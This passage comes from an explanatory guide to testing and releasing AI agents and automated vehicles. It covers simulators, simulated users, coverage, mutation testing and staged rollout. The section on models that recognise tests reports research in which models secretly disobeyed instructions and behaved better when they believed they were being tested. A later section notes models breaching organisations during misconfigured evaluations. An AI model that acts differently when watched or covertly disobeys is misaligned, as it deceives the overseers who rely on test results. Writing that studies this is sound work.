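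A weak slice doesn't reveal the cause of the failures. Customers who write about someone else's order may also have older orders or give longer explanations. To check whether it matters who placed the order, the tester can take messages that the agent handles well and change only "I ordered" to "my husband ordered". The managers must first confirm that the decision should stay the same, because the policy may treat such requests differently. If the pass rate then falls, the new phrase is at least part of the cause.

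### Models that score alike and behave differently

Brittleness can also vary between models that seem equally good. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise stop signs from photographs in which every stop sign is both red and octagonal. It gives each sign the score

a × red + (1 − a) × octagonal,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and it reports a stop sign if the score is above 0.5. On the training photographs, every stop sign scores 1 whatever the value of a. The same is true of held-out photographs from the same source. Training therefore has no reason to prefer one value over another, and chance may decide.

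On a sign that has faded to grey, the score is 1 − a. A classifier with a = 0.2 scores 0.8 and detects the sign, while one with a = 0.9 scores 0.1 and misses it. A stress test with faded signs reveals this difference, which the ordinary test set cannot show.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

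To look for brittle behaviour, a team trains the same model several times and changes only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the training examples. The team then tests every version on held-out data and on stress tests such as blurred images, faded signs or reworded messages. If the versions differ by only 0.2 points on held-out data but by 15 points on faded signs, the team can't use the held-out scores to choose between them. It can pick the version that does best under stress and confirm the choice on new stress cases. A better long-term solution is to add training examples that separate colour from shape.

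Kaplan's experiments show a related effect in language models, although he changed the training data and not just the seed. He trained some versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before answering, on correct medical advice and others on a mix of correct and subtly harmful advice. With reasoning switched on, versions trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved like those trained only on correct advice, but with it switched off, they behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Businesses often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so testers should include this setting among the contexts. The sharp contrast comes from a single small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

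The shop buys its language model from a provider and cannot retrain it with different seeds, but it can compare the models on offer. If two models both pass 92% of the ordinary scenarios, but the first passes 88% on the worst wording and the second only 60%, the shop has a good reason to choose the first.

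## Making the test environment resemble real use

The shop has compared its agents using invented customers, a test copy of its database and a payment tool that moves no money. The results apply to real customers only as far as these conditions match real use. If the exposures w(x) differ, a tester can correct for this by weighting the results. But if the agent would treat the same request differently in real use, the measured p(x) is wrong, and weighting cannot correct it.

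### What each substitute preserves

A test environment replaces parts of the real world with substitutes that are cheaper, safer or easier to repeat.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded response (a real tool's saved reply) | Real content and format | Any reaction to what the system does |
| Mock tool (code that returns prepared replies) | The way the system calls the tool, and faults on demand | Delays and quirks that nobody programmed |
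| Simulator | Consequences of the system's actions | Whatever its builders left out or got wrong |
| Simulated user (a language model playing the customer) | A conversation that adapts to the agent | The ways in which people write and react |
| Replayed traffic | Real road users and their timing | Their reactions, because they follow the recording |
| Test track | The real car, sensors and physics | The variety of public traffic |

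Suppose the agent pays the same refund twice. A recorded response reports success both times, and no account changes. A test copy of the payment system that keeps its own accounts would record both payments, so the state check would catch the error.

Mock tools are most useful for situations that are hard to produce on demand. Kohl and colleagues tested an agent that diagnoses failures in cloud services. They had mock tools return the data that a fault would produce, so they didn't have to build accounts with real faults. Their method also lets a tester script the opening of a conversation with a mocked model and then switch to the real one. The refund agent's tester could start at the tenth message of a difficult conversation this way, although the scripted replies may be ones the agent would never give. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test in which every component is a mock reveals little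 about how the real components work together.

Mocks also go out of date. If the payment company renames a field, every test with the old mock still passes while the live agent fails. To catch this, the shop can send the same few requests each night to its mock and to the payment company's test service, and compare the replies.

Testers can combine recorded data with simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) turns events from road tests into simulated scenarios by replaying two seconds of recorded data and then letting the car drive in simulation for eight. Each scenario starts from a real situation, and the car's decisions affect what happens next.

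### Checking a simulator against reality

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. A driving simulator can hide failures if it is easier than the road, and other inaccuracies can produce failures that never happen in real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it. About 94% reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data and driving behaviour.

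To validate a simulator, a team drives a set of cases on a track or road, recreates them in the simulator and runs both versions several times. It then compares signals, such as speed and steering angle, and outcomes, such as collisions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a comparison in which the same planning and control software ran in the CARLA simulator and on real roads. The researchers calculated correlations between the simulated and real signals. Correlation alone can miss a large error, because it is perfect even if every simulated value is ten times the real one.

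*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated car with a real one during extreme turns. The peak sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is moving, was 87.6° in reality and about 85° in simulation. But the simulated peak lateral acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and the simulated peak roll was only about a tenth of the real value. Engineers could use this simulator to study how far the car rotates, but not to judge whether it might tip over.

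In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found that the gap can also reverse a test's conclusion. They tested two driving systems with a small model car on indoor courses. The end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands, while the modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

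| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator made the end-to-end system look worse than it really was on the difficult course and better than it really was in the unfamiliar room. With so few runs, only the first row shows a difference between simulation and reality that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A gap such as 0 of 8 versus 4 of 8 would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

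In a further experiment, the researchers gave the modular system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles, and the real car completed all eight runs. The earlier failures had therefore come from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden. The simulated car also turned more tightly, with a radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left.

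On an easier course, neither system failed in any of the four environments. A team that validated its simulator only on that course would have found perfect agreement, so validation needs cases in which the system sometimes fails.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran such a check with a full-size car. They built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in a simulator and varied one scenario, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. They used the results to choose cases to run on the real track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in one run. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

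The remaining 6.7% matter more than they may seem to. Suppose these rates held for all cases and a car failed in 1% of simulated runs. Its failure rate on the track would be

0.01 × 0.625 + 0.99 × 0.067 ≈ 7.3%.

Nearly all of these failures would come from cases rated safe in simulation. The researchers chose their track cases deliberately, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary driving. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from samples as small as 8 and 15 runs. If 1 of 15 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 30%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results agree, which they call only a first step towards statistically defensible claims.

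Op den Camp and de Gelder would validate the simulator, the software that selects the scenarios, and the dummies and measuring equipment used on the test track. They treat simulation, proving grounds and public roads as complementary ways to test.

### Simulated customers and real people

The customer is the hardest part of the refund agent's environment to simulate. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in tau-bench with people.

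In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

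Differences in the conversations may explain this. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give order numbers and other details up front, while people waited for the agent to ask. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people gave the agent lower success rates than people did, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

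Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates with simulated customers were too low on some tasks and too high on others. They ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and selected 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. The average with simulated customers was therefore 50%. Participants in the United States averaged 45%, but the differences were much larger on some groups of tasks. People succeeded 31% of the time on the tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39% of the time on the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

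The way the researchers selected the tasks probably explains part of the first difference. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were easier than they looked. The selection does not explain the second difference, because chance should have raised that group's results slightly, towards the 68% average of all the tasks.

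The errors also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that relied on simulated customers would have missed this difference. The agent's score also depended on the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

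Instructing a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such a prompt, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall and its results diverged further from people's. Seshadri and colleagues had some success telling simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for the groups where it had been largest.

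The participants in both studies were playing roles. Someone who has really lost €80 may be more persistent or less patient than a paid volunteer, so the figures for people are approximations too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the main conclusions hold. The shop can also combine the two kinds of result, using the same principle as *Sim2Val*, which exploits the correlation between test platforms to make estimates more precise. In its standard form, the estimate is

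H + c · (S_all − S_same).

H is the pass rate with people on a small random set of scenarios, S_same is the pass rate with simulated customers on the same set, and S_all is the pass rate with simulated customers on the whole suite. The factor c depends on how closely results with people and with simulated customers are correlated. Suppose the pass rate on 200 scenarios is 78% with people and 88% with simulated customers, and the pass rate on the whole suite of 5,000 is 90% with simulated customers. The small set was apparently a little harder than average, so the estimate should be higher than 78%. If the correlation between individual results is 0.5, c is about 0.64 and the estimate is 78% + 0.64 × (90% − 88%), or about 79.3%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 265 conversations with people, so the 4,800 extra simulated conversations add about as much precision as 65 more conversations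 with people would.

### Test items in the training data

A realistic test can still mislead if the model was trained on it. Language models learn from text collected from the internet, which may include published test tasks and their answers. Testers call this contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from its training data that it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it will handle new requests.

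Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before tau-bench, and so was less likely to have been trained on the benchmark's tasks. Such contamination can also affect simulated customers. When the agent did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer, the researchers could not tell whether the newer model was more capable or had already seen the tasks.

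A tester can check for contamination by writing new versions of the published tasks with different names, dates and amounts. Suppose a model passes 90% of the published tasks and 78% of the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, so the tester also runs a model released before the original tasks were published. If that model scores 75% on both sets, the first model's drop is probably not due to difficulty.

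The shop's own scenarios are safer because nobody has published them, but employees could reveal them by pasting them into a chatbot whose provider trains on users' conversations. Rewording the agent's prompt until the suite passes can have a similar effect without any training, so the shop should keep some scenarios hidden from the people who write the prompt.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that a scenario is a test even if it has never seen that scenario before. For example, the customer may be called "Test User", her email address may end in "example.com", or the database may contain only twenty orders. If the model behaves more carefully when it detects such signs, it will succeed more often in the test than in real use.

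In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied whether models recognise that they are being tested. In one experimental training run, the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models also secretly disobeyed instructions less often when they believed they were in a test, which is evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Researchers look for recognition in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, so they can miss cases in which it recognises a test but does not mention it.

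A small calculation shows what such a rise can do to a score. Suppose the refund agent has a pass rate of 99% when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't. With recognition in 2% of runs, its measured pass rate is

0.02 × 99% + 0.98 × 80% ≈ 80.4%.

When the agent recognizes that it is being tested in 20.6% of runs, its measured rate of acceptable results is 83.9%. If it recognized the test in 27% of runs, it would appear to meet the shop's 85% threshold, although real customers would still get an acceptable result only 80% of the time.

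Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives weak evidence of how recognising a test affects its behaviour, because the agent may recognise some kinds of scenario more easily than others. A better method is to run each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the pass rates differ, the second is more trustworthy, but it may still overstate performance if the agent sometimes recognises that version as a test too.

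The shop can remove many of these signs by building scenarios from real conversations. The tester replays a recorded conversation up to one of the customer's messages and lets the new agent write the next reply, so everything the agent has read up to that point is real apart from the personal details. The tester must remove those first, and should replace them with plausible names and addresses, since a label such as "[NAME]" would also be a sign of a test. After the agent's first reply, the rest of the recording is of little use because the real customer was answering someone else, so a simulated customer has to take over.

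### From shadow mode to a small share of customers

In shadow mode, a new system receives the same real inputs as the system already in use, but its actions have no effect. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a week and runs the agent in shadow mode for two weeks. The agent receives a copy of every customer's message and can look up orders, but the harness records its refund calls without carrying them out. Employees handle the requests as usual.

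The tester then compares the agent's decisions with the employees'. A disagreement may be the employee's mistake, so someone has to review a sample of the disagreements, along with some of the agreements, since both may be wrong. Shadow mode provides real customers and real orders, but like a recording, it can't show how a customer would have responded to a different reply. Similarly, while a person drives a car, the software can calculate when it would have braked, but not how the driver behind would have reacted.

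The next stage is to let the agent serve a few customers. The shop chooses 500 at random, 5% of a week's requests, and has employees review every conversation within a day. Before the stage starts, it adopts a rollback rule, which sends all new requests back to employees as soon as either of these things happens:

- the agent refunds money to a wrong account
- the number of wrong decisions reaches 60

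An agent that is wrong 15% of the time, the most the shop tolerates, has about a 98% chance of reaching the limit of 60 wrong decisions. An agent that is wrong 8% of the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. At €6 each, 60 wrong decisions cost the shop €360, so the rule also limits the shop's losses.

The 500-customer stage is less informative about wrong-account mistakes. If the agent makes one in every 100 conversations, there is a 99% chance that at least one will occur during the stage. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 39%. Finishing the stage without such a mistake is a reason to expand to 2,500 customers, under a new rule set in advance, but it doesn't show that the agent meets the requirement.

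The shop should wait a week or two before expanding, because some customers complain only after they have checked their bank statements. Complaints and customer surveys can reveal problems that a state check misses. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that a third of the conversations that passed tau-bench's state check were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Rolling back stops new mistakes but does not recover money already paid. The shop also needs a plan for customers who are in the middle of a conversation with the agent when it rolls back, and should rehearse that plan before the stage begins.

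### Tests that do harm

A test can cause harm before the system is released. If somebody leaves the password for the live payment system in the test settings, a script that tries random inputs on the refund tool could send real money. An agent working with a copy of the customer database could email the real people in it.

Agents with broader abilities can do more damage. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testers have to isolate the test environment and check the isolation before they start the agent, because labelling an environment as a test does not isolate it.

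For the refund agent, the test environment should have no connection to the internet or to the shop's live systems, except to addresses that the tests need. Like the €200 limit, this restriction belongs in code outside the agent's control, not in the prompt. The passwords in the environment should not work anywhere else. Before each series of runs, a script should try to reach a forbidden address and make a live payment of one cent, and the tests should start only if both attempts fail. An employee needs a way to stop all runs at once, and the logs should record every attempted connection so that the team can check afterwards whether any run reached a forbidden address.

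An isolated test can still be realistic. The copied database can contain thousands of plausible orders, and the payment tool can return the same messages as the live one, as long as every address belongs to the shop and no payment can leave the test system.

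## Judging whether the suite is adequate and the system ready for release

Once its test environment is isolated and realistic, the shop can run the whole suite. If every scenario passes, the agent may be good, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. The managers therefore need evidence about the suite as well as the agent before they decide on a release. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's tests are sufficient, so teams rely on their own judgement.

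### What coverage can count

A coverage measure gives the share of something that the tests have reached. Testers can count at least four things.

| What the tester counts | What 100% means | A fault that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines or branches of code | Tests ran every line, or took every decision each way | The model misreads the returns policy |
| Neurons (the units of a neural network) | Every unit exceeded a chosen level of activity | Right and wrong answers activate the same units |
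| Scenarios | Every listed combination of factor values occurred | It depends on a factor nobody listed |
| Action sequences | The agent produced every order of tool calls it is capable of | The sequence is right but the amount is wrong |

Code coverage still works well for the harness, where an unexecuted branch might be the permission check. Scenario coverage, including t-way coverage, is only as good as the list of factors.

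Action sequences are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many the agent can produce. Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including those they have not seen. If the tests produce d different sequences, of which f₁ occur once and f₂ occur twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2·f₂).

Suppose the refund agent produces 14 different sequences in 500 runs, six of them once and three twice. The estimated total number of sequences is 14 + 36/6 = 20, so the tests have covered about 70% of them. The tester should read the six sequences that appeared once, since one may show the agent paying before looking up the order. If the next run produces a fifteenth sequence, the estimate rises to about 23 and coverage falls to 65%, which shows that the agent's behaviour varies more than the tester had thought.

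AgentAssay combines five coverage measures (sequences, tools, states, extreme parameter values and models) into one score, their geometric mean. If the tests cover only 10% of the extreme values but 100% of the other four, the score is still 63%, so the shop will learn more from the five separate figures.

### Evidence against neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage because code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. In three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a full test set of 10,000 images activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons. The measure can therefore distinguish between test suites, but it is useful only if suites with higher coverage also find more faults.

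*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether neuron coverage correlates with faults in four image classifiers. It grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. It then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes and compared their coverage with the number of faults they contained. The correlation was statistically significant in 2 of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. A simpler measure, how much the images in a set differed from one another, correlated with faults in all 15 comparisons on three of the classifiers, though only weakly (0.26 to 0.39).

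*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier. Across 200 test sets, those with a larger share of these images tended to have lower coverage on one of the more elaborate measures (correlation −0.54). Adversarial images are an imperfect substitute for the errors that occur in ordinary use, but coverage measures also do poorly as a guide for generating tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that coverage-driven methods uncovered fewer defects than methods that use the network's gradients to find input changes that cause errors.

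Supporters of the idea responded with better measures. *NPC* (2022) follows paths through the network, much as testers follow paths through a program. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes NLC, which replaces the activity threshold with measures of how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. The paper lists eight requirements for a coverage measure and, in its own assessment, only NLC meets them all.

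In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. For a single unit, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the +5 and −5 pair comes first and 100 if it comes last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide software that generates tests.

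Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested older and newer coverage measures, including NLC, on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly responded to novelty. They were better at detecting variety, as coverage rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups.

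Neuron coverage is therefore at best a sign that a suite is varied. The refund agent's tester cannot calculate it, because the shop has no access to the internals of its provider's model, but she can judge variety from the customers' messages instead.

### Damaging the agent on purpose

A test can execute a line of code, or lead the agent through an unusual sequence, without checking the result. Mutation testing, which Jarma and colleagues used on statistical models, exposes such weak tests by planting small faults and seeing whether the tests detect them. Each faulty version is called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite detects, excluding equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original.

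Much of an agent's behaviour comes from its prompt, tools and model, so Bhardwaj proposes damaging those. A tester can delete an instruction, remove a tool or falsify its description, swap the model, or truncate the text the agent receives. Each mutant differs from the original in only one way, which makes the result easier to interpret.

In an invented example, the shop starts with five scenarios: an ordinary return, a late return, a gift-card return, an order over €200 and an order not yet delivered. All are short English conversations with working tools. The tester creates six mutants and runs every scenario 100 times on each mutant and on the original, which takes 3,500 runs. She counts a mutant as detected if the pass rate of any scenario falls by at least 15 percentage points, which would rarely happen by chance.

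| Damage | Largest fall in a pass rate | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the gift-card rule from the prompt | 92% to 30% (gift card) | Yes |
| Remove the tool that looks up delivery dates | 90% to 41% (late return) | Yes |
| Swap in a cheaper model | 91% to 72% (over €200) | Yes |
| Change the payment tool's description to say that a timeout means no money moved | 93% to 91% (ordinary) | No |
| Show the agent only the last three messages | 90% to 88% (late return) | No |
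| Change "decline politely" to "decline courteously" in the prompt | 91% to 89% (over €200) | No |

The change to "courteously" should make no difference, so the tester excludes it as equivalent. The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. From the two undetected faults, she can tell which scenarios to add: a payment that times out after the money has moved, and a long conversation in which the customer gives her order number at the start.

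The tester should be stricter than Bhardwaj about which mutants to exclude. He lets testers presume that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference. If those runs use the same five scenarios, this rule also excludes the timeout and the shortened conversation, and the score becomes 3 out of 3. Someone should instead use the returns policy to decide whether the damage ought to matter.

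His definition of detection is also too broad for a release decision. It includes any significant shift in the agent's outputs or steps, even if the pass rate stays the same. A different model will usually write longer or shorter replies, so a model swap could count as detected when no test failed. The shop should count a change as detected only if the pass rate falls.

Bhardwaj offers a proof that a suite with a high mutation score is likely to detect real deterioration. The proof assumes that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones, and he acknowledges that nobody has validated this for agents at scale. His experiments included mutation analysis, but he reports only token use, cost and delay for that stage.

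### What developers of agents test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub. They found conventional tests in 137 projects (87.3%) and security or safety tests in 95 (60.5%). Only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or other adversarial attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page. The researchers identified a route by which untrusted text could influence a later action in 45 projects, only one of which had adversarial tests.

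In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of ten large agent systems. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that turns a reply into a tool call. On average, the tests executed 44% of these lines and detected 34% of the faults seeded in them. About 38% of the seeded faults were in code that no test reached. Another 26% were in code that the tests executed without failing, so more coverage alone would not have exposed them.

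The mutation scores ranged from 4% for RD-Agent, which automates data research, to 71% for the coding assistant Kimi Code. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable test helpers that imitate valid model replies and tool results, making unusual situations easier to test. In a sample of 700 decision points from all ten systems, tests covered every outcome for half of the policy checks but only 18% of the error-recovery decisions. The refund agent's response to a payment timeout falls into this poorly tested category.

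The gaps left real faults undetected. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator for harness code and used it to find 122 bugs in the latest versions of the systems. The systems' developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted. Developers can test for such bugs cheaply by replacing the model with a mock.

A repository shows only what its developers published. A company may keep its adversarial tests private, hire outside attackers, or rely on protections in a hosted service that the public code does not include. A published test file, meanwhile, may not check anything important. Dai and colleagues therefore say that their counts do not measure how well the safeguards work in use. Xiong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by running the tests, but they chose popular projects with working test suites, so less prominent agents may do worse. Neither study shows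 how often users experience failures.

### Safety cases and the UN rules for automated driving

Coverage figures and mutation scores measure the tests, but managers have to decide whether the agent is ready for release. A safety case is a document that sets out why a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two.

The shop might claim that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 sends money to a wrong account, and give as evidence 3,100 runs without such a payment. It then has to explain why those runs resemble real requests and why the state check would have caught a wrong payment. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that none of the runs involved an order paid partly by gift card and partly by credit card.

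In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted regulations on automated driving that rely on a safety case. Op den Camp and de Gelder described the underlying method in 2025, while UN experts were still developing it, so the final rules may differ in detail. The method combines five kinds of evidence:

- simulations, which can cover many scenarios quickly and safely
- tests on a closed track
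- tests on public roads
- an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, tools and safety management
- monitoring and reporting after release

The manufacturer must also show that its test tools are credible by documenting how it validated them. After release, monitoring should reveal when cars behave differently from the system that passed the assessment, including after a software update.

Regulators could instead require every car to pass a fixed list of tests. Such a list is easy to apply, treats all manufacturers alike and leaves them little room to win approval through persuasive writing. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that road authorities want unambiguous results that they can explain to politicians and the public, which is easier with a list than with a long argument. But manufacturers can tune their cars to a published list. Even if 20 tests were a random sample of real traffic, passing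 all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

A safety case can address the whole operational domain and the particular weaknesses of one design. Its main drawback is that the manufacturer writes it and chooses the evidence. An authority without enough experts, or without access to the raw results, may approve a well-written case for a dangerous car.

The two approaches can be combined. UN Regulation 157 on lane keeping already includes some requirements with a clear pass or fail and others that need an argument. Authorities can also publish what Op den Camp and de Gelder call acceptable means of compliance, which are standard procedures that count as proof. A manufacturer may use another method if it demonstrates equivalent safety. For a system as varied as an automated car, a safety case seems the better basis for approval, provided the authority can also run tests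 that it chooses and the manufacturer has not seen.

### Deciding whether to release the refund agent

The shop has added the missing scenarios, fixed the faults they exposed and run the suite again. To keep the example short, we consider only three results. Each scenario has a threshold of 85%.

| Scenario | Acceptable runs out of 200 | 95% interval | Verdict | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
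| Ordinary return | 188 (94%) | 90–97% | Pass | 90% |
| Order over €200 | 174 (87%) | 82–91% | Inconclusive | 8% |
| Gift-card return | 150 (75%) | 69–80% | Fail | 2% |

The three results average 93% when weighted by each scenario's share of requests, but a good average cannot make up for the failed scenario. In AgentAssay's scheme, a failed suite blocks the release, and a person reviews an inconclusive one.

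More runs may settle the verdict on orders over €200, but it would take many. If the true pass rate is 87%, a new test needs about 1,200 runs for an even chance of passing and about 2,400 for a four-in-five chance. More runs won't make the gift-card scenario pass, because its whole interval is below the threshold.

It could narrow the operational domain by adding ordinary code that checks how the customer paid before the agent sees the request, and sends every gift-card case to an employee. That would be about 200 of the 10,000 requests each week. The acceptable outcome for the gift-card scenario would then be a handover, and the tester would have to check the new code, including on orders paid only partly by gift card. She should also rerun the other scenarios, since the change could divert requests that the agent handles well.

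The shop could require human approval. Its policy already requires an employee to approve refunds above €200, but if the agent wrongly declines such a request, there is no refund to approve and no employee sees the mistake. The employee therefore has to review refusals as well.

Reviewing all 800 such requests a week at two minutes each takes about 27 hours. If the agent is wrong 13% of the time, the review prevents about 100 mistakes at €6 each, saving the shop around €600. The employee's wages may well exceed that, so the review makes most sense as a temporary measure that also produces 800 checked decisions a week. People who approve one correct decision after another may stop reading carefully. The shop can measure this by inserting a few wrong decisions and counting how many the employee catches, which is in effect a mutation test of the reviewer.

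Finally, the shop could delay the release and improve the agent. Delay is the right choice if the failure could do serious harm and the shop has no reliable way to keep those cases from the agent. Delay would also be right if the agent had sent money to wrong accounts too often, because that problem could affect any request.

Here the managers can reasonably approve a limited release in which the agent handles ordinary returns, an employee reviews every decision on orders over €200, and employees handle gift cards themselves. The approval should state the exact version of the model, prompt and tools, and when the managers will reconsider the limits. The release still proceeds in stages, with the rollback rule described earlier.

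### Keeping the suite useful

Test results apply only to the version the shop tested. The shop should rerun the suite after every change to the model, prompt, tools or harness, even one meant to affect only one scenario. A provider can also update a model without announcing it, so the shop needs a small set of scenarios to run every night. If performance on that set falls significantly, the shop runs the full suite.

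When the agent fails with a real customer, the tester turns the case into a new scenario. She removes the customer's personal details and confirms that the old version of the agent fails on the scenario. She also writes several variants, because a repair that works for one message may not work for another. These scenarios belong in the stress suite, not the representative one.

Scenarios can also leak, either to the public or into the examples that developers use to improve the prompt. The tester moves a leaked scenario to a set for routine checks and writes a replacement that developers haven't seen. If the returns policy changes, she must also revise the expected results, or the suite will still test against the old rules.

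Changing the suite makes scores from different months hard to compare. If the pass rate falls from 94% to 90% after the tester has replaced 50 scenarios, the new ones may simply be harder. She can find out by running the previous version of the agent on the new suite.

### School buses and robotaxis

In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo announced a software recall in the United States because its cars could illegally drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents, recorded by cameras on its buses. The district said several occurred after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

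Outsiders cannot tell from the incidents whether Waymo's tests lacked school buses or included them in too few contexts. Traffic law requires drivers to stop for these buses, so a tester who worked through the law would have found the basic scenario. Choosing the contexts is harder. They should include buses approached from the front, from behind and from a side street, buses partly hidden by other vehicles, and children who cross after the car has stopped and waited.

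The suite also needs enough runs to reveal infrequent failures. If a car wrongly passed 2% of stopped school buses, ten test encounters would reveal no violation 82% of the time, while 150 would reveal at least one 95% of the time. Ordinary test driving includes few such encounters, especially during school holidays, so the tester has to create them in simulation and on a track. After a repair, the tester should rerun the whole range of bus scenarios, not just the recorded incidents, and ask the school district for new recordings, because its cameras can capture violations that the company's own monitoring misses.
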